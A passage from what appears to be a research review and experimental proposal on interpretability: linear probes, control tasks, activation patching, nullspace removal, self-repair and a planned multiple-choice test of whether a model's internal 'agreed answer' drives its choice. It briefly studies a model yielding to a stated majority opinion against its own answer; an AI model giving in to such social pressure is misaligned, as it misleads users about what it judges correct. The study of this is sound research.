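Successive answers are weak evidence because they share most of their input. The second request comes after the same text as the first, plus a few more lines, so a mistake in the earlier text can affect both answers. Ten answers whose errors had a correlation of 0.9 would count as only about 1.1 independent answers, by the kind of estimate that Batra and colleagues used for debating agents.

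Waiting for longer agreement helps only partly. When Mo and colleagues stopped the reasoning after 12 successive matching answers, 10.6% of the stops still produced an answer that the model would later have abandoned. Requiring 24 or 30 matches lowered this to about 7%, but by then the model had usually done most of its reasoning.

A linear probe trained on these early answers could learn to predict only the answers that one wording of the request produces. Its predictions should also match the answers to other wordings before they count as evidence of an agreed answer at that point. Multiple-choice questions would need particular care, because two random guesses among four options agree a quarter of the time, while guesses at an open-ended mathematics problem almost never do.

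## Whether the model uses the signal to choose its answer

Even if a probe identifies the favoured option in every wording, order and language, the model might not use the probed signal to choose its answer. Showing that it does takes several kinds of evidence, each supporting a different conclusion.

| Finding | Experiment | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe picks the favoured option | The activations contain enough information to work out the answer |
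| Selective | The probe beats controls with random labels | The model, not the probe, has made the answer easy to read |
| Transferable | The same weights work under new conditions | One code covers those conditions |
| Sufficient | Inserting the state for sulfide makes the model choose sulfide | Later layers can respond to the state |
| Necessary | Removing the information weakens the preference | The model relies on the information |
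| Mediating | A changed question changes the answer through this state | The state carries that change in ordinary processing |

The rows list findings roughly from weak to strong, but a later finding can hold without the earlier ones. For example, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports vectors that steer a model towards a task even though the logit lens cannot decode the task from them.

### Control tasks and unused information

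*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the standard check for selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. The probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and used that label in every sentence. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points.

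*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control task is too unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy.

In multiple-choice experiments that test probes on new questions, memorised words are a smaller problem than the risk that a probe learns which positions in the list tend to hold the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar problem. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help when patched into another run. Earlier activations help more often, so one control shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model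 and 0.26 in another. The equivalent for multiple-choice questions is to shuffle the labels separately for each position, for example among all the fourth options in the dataset. A probe that has only learned that the fourth option is often the answer would do equally well on real and shuffled labels.

Other recent papers add more controls. *Excess Separability* (2026) also requires a comparison with the best classifier that uses only surface differences in the text, and *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares its probes with random directions as well as random labels. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a control revealed six false positives. Non-linear probes ranked the right colour in their top ten at least 82% of the time, but the task had only about eight colours, and the control probes did as well or better.

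A selective probe can still read information that the model does not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these networks recovered the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a probe on a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When another network of the same type started from random vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

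A language model could similarly encode which option most people would choose, because this helps it predict text in general, without using that information to answer the question it is given.

### Interventions that work by the wrong route

Inserting a state seems to test its use directly, but the insertion can create an effect that never occurs in ordinary processing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 2 when the model favours oxide and −2 when it favours sulfide, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. An experimenter now copies the part along v = (1, 1)/√2 from the oxide run into the sulfide run:

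(−2, 0) + [v·(4, 0)] v = (−2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2)

The intervention has set the second coordinate to 2, a value it has in neither run, and the model may switch to oxide through this dormant pathway. Copying the whole activation would have given (2, 0) and left the answer unchanged, because later layers ignore the first coordinate.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove more generally that if an activation is the sum of perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to the effect of copying the whole, as long as the changes are small enough for a linear approximation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction. In the example, the part along v adds 2 to the second coordinate, and the part along (1, −1)/√2 subtracts 2.

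Methods that search for the largest effect tend to find such parts. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction for the sentiment of film reviews in the last state before the output. In six small models, copying this direction moved the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the entire review did. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the review rather than to make the effect as large as possible. They recommend comparing every learned intervention with copying the whole state.

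In Wong and colleagues' patching experiments on Llama, when the contents had moved, symbol-aligned patches restored 0.747 of the clean answer along the probe direction but only 0.178 with the whole activation. The rest of the activation must have counteracted the effect of the probe direction, so 0.747 overstates the net effect of those states.

Dormant pathways are hard to detect in real models because nobody knows the right mechanism in advance, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted some in four language models. The planted units were inactive on every test prompt and activated only when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. One task was to continue a sentence about, for example, a king with "he" or "she". When DAS was trained on the altered models, 81 to 100% of its successes on this task depended mainly on the planted units, if those units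 caused visibly unusual activity in single neurons.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range, sometimes harmlessly. Checking whether patched activations resembled natural ones did not identify the false successes in Liu and Chen's pronoun task. Two common distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so the false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were.

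Liu and Chen got better results from a check further downstream. They restricted later neurons to the values they take in ordinary runs with the same output, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This identified false successes with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00, but it became unreliable when the planted pathway kept every neuron within its usual range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual neuron activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a grammar task when DAS could not use the directions that normally carry the answer. False successes may therefore be rare in ordinary patching and much more common in searches that can use any direction that works.

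The effect of steering also depends on its strength. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), steering a small vision-language model along a probe's direction improved its counting more than steering along random directions did, but the benefit shrank when the steps became too large.

### Removing the information

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model needs a property for its predictions by deleting that property from its activations. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, removed the directions it used, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection, until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They used BERT, which predicted words correctly about 94% of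 the time before any removal. The table shows percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could easily detect the start of a phrase, but removing this information did no harm, so BERT did not seem to need it at that point. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not detectably correlate with the damage from removal. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct labels again and retrained the output layer. For parts of speech, this restored accuracy to 92.7%, which suggests that the missing property explained most of the damage.

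Later work found that the method can remove far too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the part-of-speech experiment, applying 765 projections to vectors with only 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 14.6%, but the same number of random projections lowered it even further, to 4.9%. The paper also tested mean projection, which removes one direction for each class, calculated as the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the others. Accuracy fell to 65.4% after removing 45 such directions, compared with 93.9% after removing 45 random ones. With LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, accuracy was 71.0%. These results show that BERT does use parts of speech, but depends on them much less than the original method suggested.

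Removing too little of a signal can be just as misleading, because the model may seem not to use the signal when it does. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a model writes the same value y in two coordinates, (y, y). If a probe reads the first coordinate and an experimenter deletes it, leaving (0, y), the probe fails. A new probe can still read y from the second coordinate. If the model also gets y from the second coordinate, its output stays the same, even though that output depends entirely on y.

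Jiang tested small networks that had learned tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an even number of ones so far. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction from one network, a newly trained probe was as accurate as before, at 98.8%. On two of the three tasks, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when a single direction was deleted. Deleting directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues did, removed 78 to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed at most 3.9%.

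The small effects of editing single features in the Gemma audit are therefore weak evidence that the models do not use what those features encode. In a multiple-choice prompt, the favoured option could also be readable at several positions, such as after each option, after the whole list and just before the answer. An experimenter who removes it from one position should train new probes at the others to check whether it is still readable there.

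Even removing all the linear information does not always settle whether the model uses the signal. In one of Jiang's networks, linear probes could no longer recover the target, but the network still solved the task. It may have encoded the target non-linearly.

### Compensation by later layers

A model can also keep its answer because later components make up for what was removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same behaviour in several model families. The compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss.

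The best-known example concerns sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main attention heads for this task lowers the margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads take over. The effect of removing all eleven heads together is 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

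Gong and colleagues look for such backups by removing every other head twice, once from the intact model and once after the main heads are gone:

growth of head u = effect of removing u without the main heads − effect of removing u with them

A backup head has little effect in the intact model and a much larger effect after other heads are disabled. This score separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model.

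Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that such components switch on after damage. They think that many of them oppose the main signal all the time, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models, where one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the value for the opposite verdict). The contribution E of a later component r followed a straight line:

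E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Components with a negative γ are counterweights. Suppose the main signal adds 3 logits to the margin and a counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 subtracts 1. Setting λ to 0 removes the signal's 3 logits, but the counterweight then adds 0.5, so the margin falls by only 1.5. Of 81 later components, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the effects at strengths in between.

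A model may still use a signal even if removing it once has little effect on the answer. Testing the intervention at several strengths gives a better measure of the effect, and examining later components shows whether they have compensated for the removal.

### Following a changed question

The most informative interventions compare two ordinary runs. If "lead" replaces "silicon" in the example question, the right answer changes from oxide to sulfide, while the options and their letters stay the same. Let z be the logit of sulfide's letter minus the logit of oxide's. The total effect T of the new question and the part G that passes through a chosen state are

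T = z(lead) − z(silicon)

G = z(silicon, with the state copied from lead) − z(silicon)

If z is −3 for silicon and 2 for lead, T is 5. If copying the state raises z from −3 to 0, G is 3, so the state accounts for 60% of the change. Unlike steering with an arbitrary vector, copying the state uses a value that the model produced for a real question.

A high share is not always informative. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that copying the entire last state before the output always gives G = T, because the answer then depends only on that state. A high share is informative when a small part of an earlier state carries much of the change, and when the result still holds after the options oxide and sulfide swap letters.

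### A count that does not reach the output

A model can give a wrong answer even when a linear probe can decode the right one from its activations. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked small models how often "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Yet a linear probe could predict the true length of such lists almost perfectly, even at the layers where the wrong answer took over. It explained 95 to 99.7% of the variance in length in three models that miscounted.

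Venkatesh used the logit lens to link the error to a late feedforward block. In the 1B model, the top-ranked number was 12 before this block and 8 after it, for every list of 8 to 15 words that Venkatesh examined. Without the block, the model still answered 8 for 10 apples and answered 16 for 12, so the block influenced the error but did not replace a correct answer that the model would otherwise have given. The 3B model improved more when Venkatesh replaced the block's output with its average from lists of different words. It was then right for 8, 9 and 11 apples but wrong for 10, 12 and 15.

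The probe results come from only 13 prompts with 3 to 15 repeated words. Each additional "apple" also makes the prompt one token longer, so the probe could be detecting prompt length rather than the number of apples. Adding varying amounts of unrelated text would separate the two.

A larger study gives stronger evidence that the count is available. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, tested seven models on lists of different words. When a model answered wrongly, a probe still found the true count 85 to 96% of the time, while a probe with shuffled labels was right about 7% of the time. A probe for the number the model gave did worse on the same activations, scoring only 40 to 76%.

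The cause of the errors is less clear. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of a late feedforward block, which corrected 20 to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which made the same kind of error. In Qwen, the change also made 182 correct answers wrong while fixing 84. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) proposes that the count lies in directions that the output layer barely uses, and finds that retraining nine rows of the output matrix is enough to repair the errors. If so, the errors can occur without a later layer overwriting the count.

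The choice of probe label matters in research on agreed answers. Llama-3.2-3B correctly answers 10 when commas separate the apples, but answers 14 when spaces do. A probe might read 10 in both cases, but this would not be an internal consensus representation, even though it would look like a shared answer, because the state for 10 does not determine the model's output when spaces are used.

### A test on multiple-choice questions

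None of the experiments above combines all these steps for an agreed answer. The following design could do so in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 12 or 27 billion parameters, which have public sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

The questions come in pairs with the same four options but different answers, like those about silicon and lead. Anything that depends only on the option list picks the same option for both questions, so it can be right on at most one. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for paired tasks. The questions should also let the model judge each option separately, which rules out odd-one-out questions.

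The experimenters fix the conditions before they collect any data. Two wordings, four option orders, two sets of letters and two languages give 32 neutral versions of each question. Across the four orders, each option appears once in each position. No prompt contains an earlier answer, and the model replies immediately with a letter.

Further versions of the prompt include a claim that most people chose a particular option. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns that switching such a cue from one option to another can change both which option it names and whether it agrees with the answer under study. With four options, the experimenters can avoid this by having the supposed majority choose each of the three options that the model does not favour. The named option then varies, but the cue always disagrees with the model's answer.

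The probe's label is the model's own choice, which is the answer content with the highest average logit over the 32 neutral versions, provided it wins by a margin set in advance. If this agreed answer is wrong on 5% of questions, the experimenters need 4,000 questions to find 200 wrong answers. With 200 cases, a score of 60% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 7 points either way. A second model should answer the same questions, to provide cases where the two models disagree.

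The experimenters then train a linear probe to identify the favoured option from activations at the line break after each option. They use English prompts with one wording, the letters A to D and two of the orders. They also select the single sparse feature that best identifies the favoured option in the same activations. They test both, unchanged, on new questions and all the other conditions. The baselines are a probe trained with labels shuffled within each list position and a classifier that uses only the text.

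The test data should stay sealed until the analysis is final. Sion's own experiment tested whether a model encodes a path it does not choose. On sealed data, a probe got both members of a pair right in 2.0% of cases, compared with 19.5% for a baseline given the text and the model's choice.

Sion also found that scoring questions in pairs can make guessing look better than it is. With two possible answers, independent guesses would get both questions in a pair right 25% of the time. But a probe that always gives the two questions different answers gets both right 50% of the time, even if it can't tell which answer belongs to which question. The main score should therefore count questions separately, and the statistical test should treat each pair as one unit.

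Three interventions follow, all under conditions that played no part in training:

- Exchange the probe's readings for the favoured option and one other option, which keeps both values close to their natural range.
- Remove the signal from all the options with mean projection or LEACE, then train new probes there and at later positions to check that it is gone.
- Replace the silicon question with the lead question and measure how much of the change in the answer passes through the signal.

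Each intervention needs a control that uses random directions matched to the original in number, size of change and natural variance. Copying the whole activation serves as the reference, and half-strength interventions show whether the effect grows steadily with strength. Liu and Chen's restriction on later neurons tests for dormant pathways. The experimenters repeat the interventions with the selected sparse feature.

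The four views predict different results. The last column applies to the sparse feature, because under the sceptical view a linear probe might succeed where the feature fails.

| Test | Option before letter | Answer probabilities | Answer not given | Format and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed answer is wrong | Marks the model's choice | Marks the model's choice and ranks the rest by probability | Marks the correct option if the model knows it | Marks no option reliably in new formats |
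| Model yields to the majority | Marks the new choice | Marks the new choice | Still marks the original answer | Follows the wording of the prompt |
| Readings exchanged | Choice moves to the other option, whatever its letter | No firm prediction | Choice moves in neutral prompts, less under pressure | No more effect than random, or one letter gains |
| Signal removed | Preference weakens | No firm prediction | Preference weakens mainly in neutral prompts | Confidence changes more than the choice |

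The first two views agree about most readings and could both be right. A model might score the options by the probability it assigns them and then use these scores to choose. The exchange would show whether the model uses the signal this way or the signal only reflects the probabilities, since earlier steering along a correctness direction strengthened whichever answer the model already preferred.

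Prompts that include a majority opinion need a stricter baseline. In these prompts, the majority never supports the agreed answer, so a probe that only rules out the majority's option would find the original answer by guessing a third of the time rather than a quarter. The probe's readings would count as evidence of a hidden answer only if it did clearly better than a third on questions where the model gave in to the majority.

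The signal would count as an internal consensus representation only if it transferred to the new conditions and showed the expected effect in all three interventions. If the readings transfer but the model's choice stays the same after the signal is exchanged and after its confirmed removal, the signal would resemble the count in Venkatesh's models. A probe can read that count at the same layers where the model settles on a different number.
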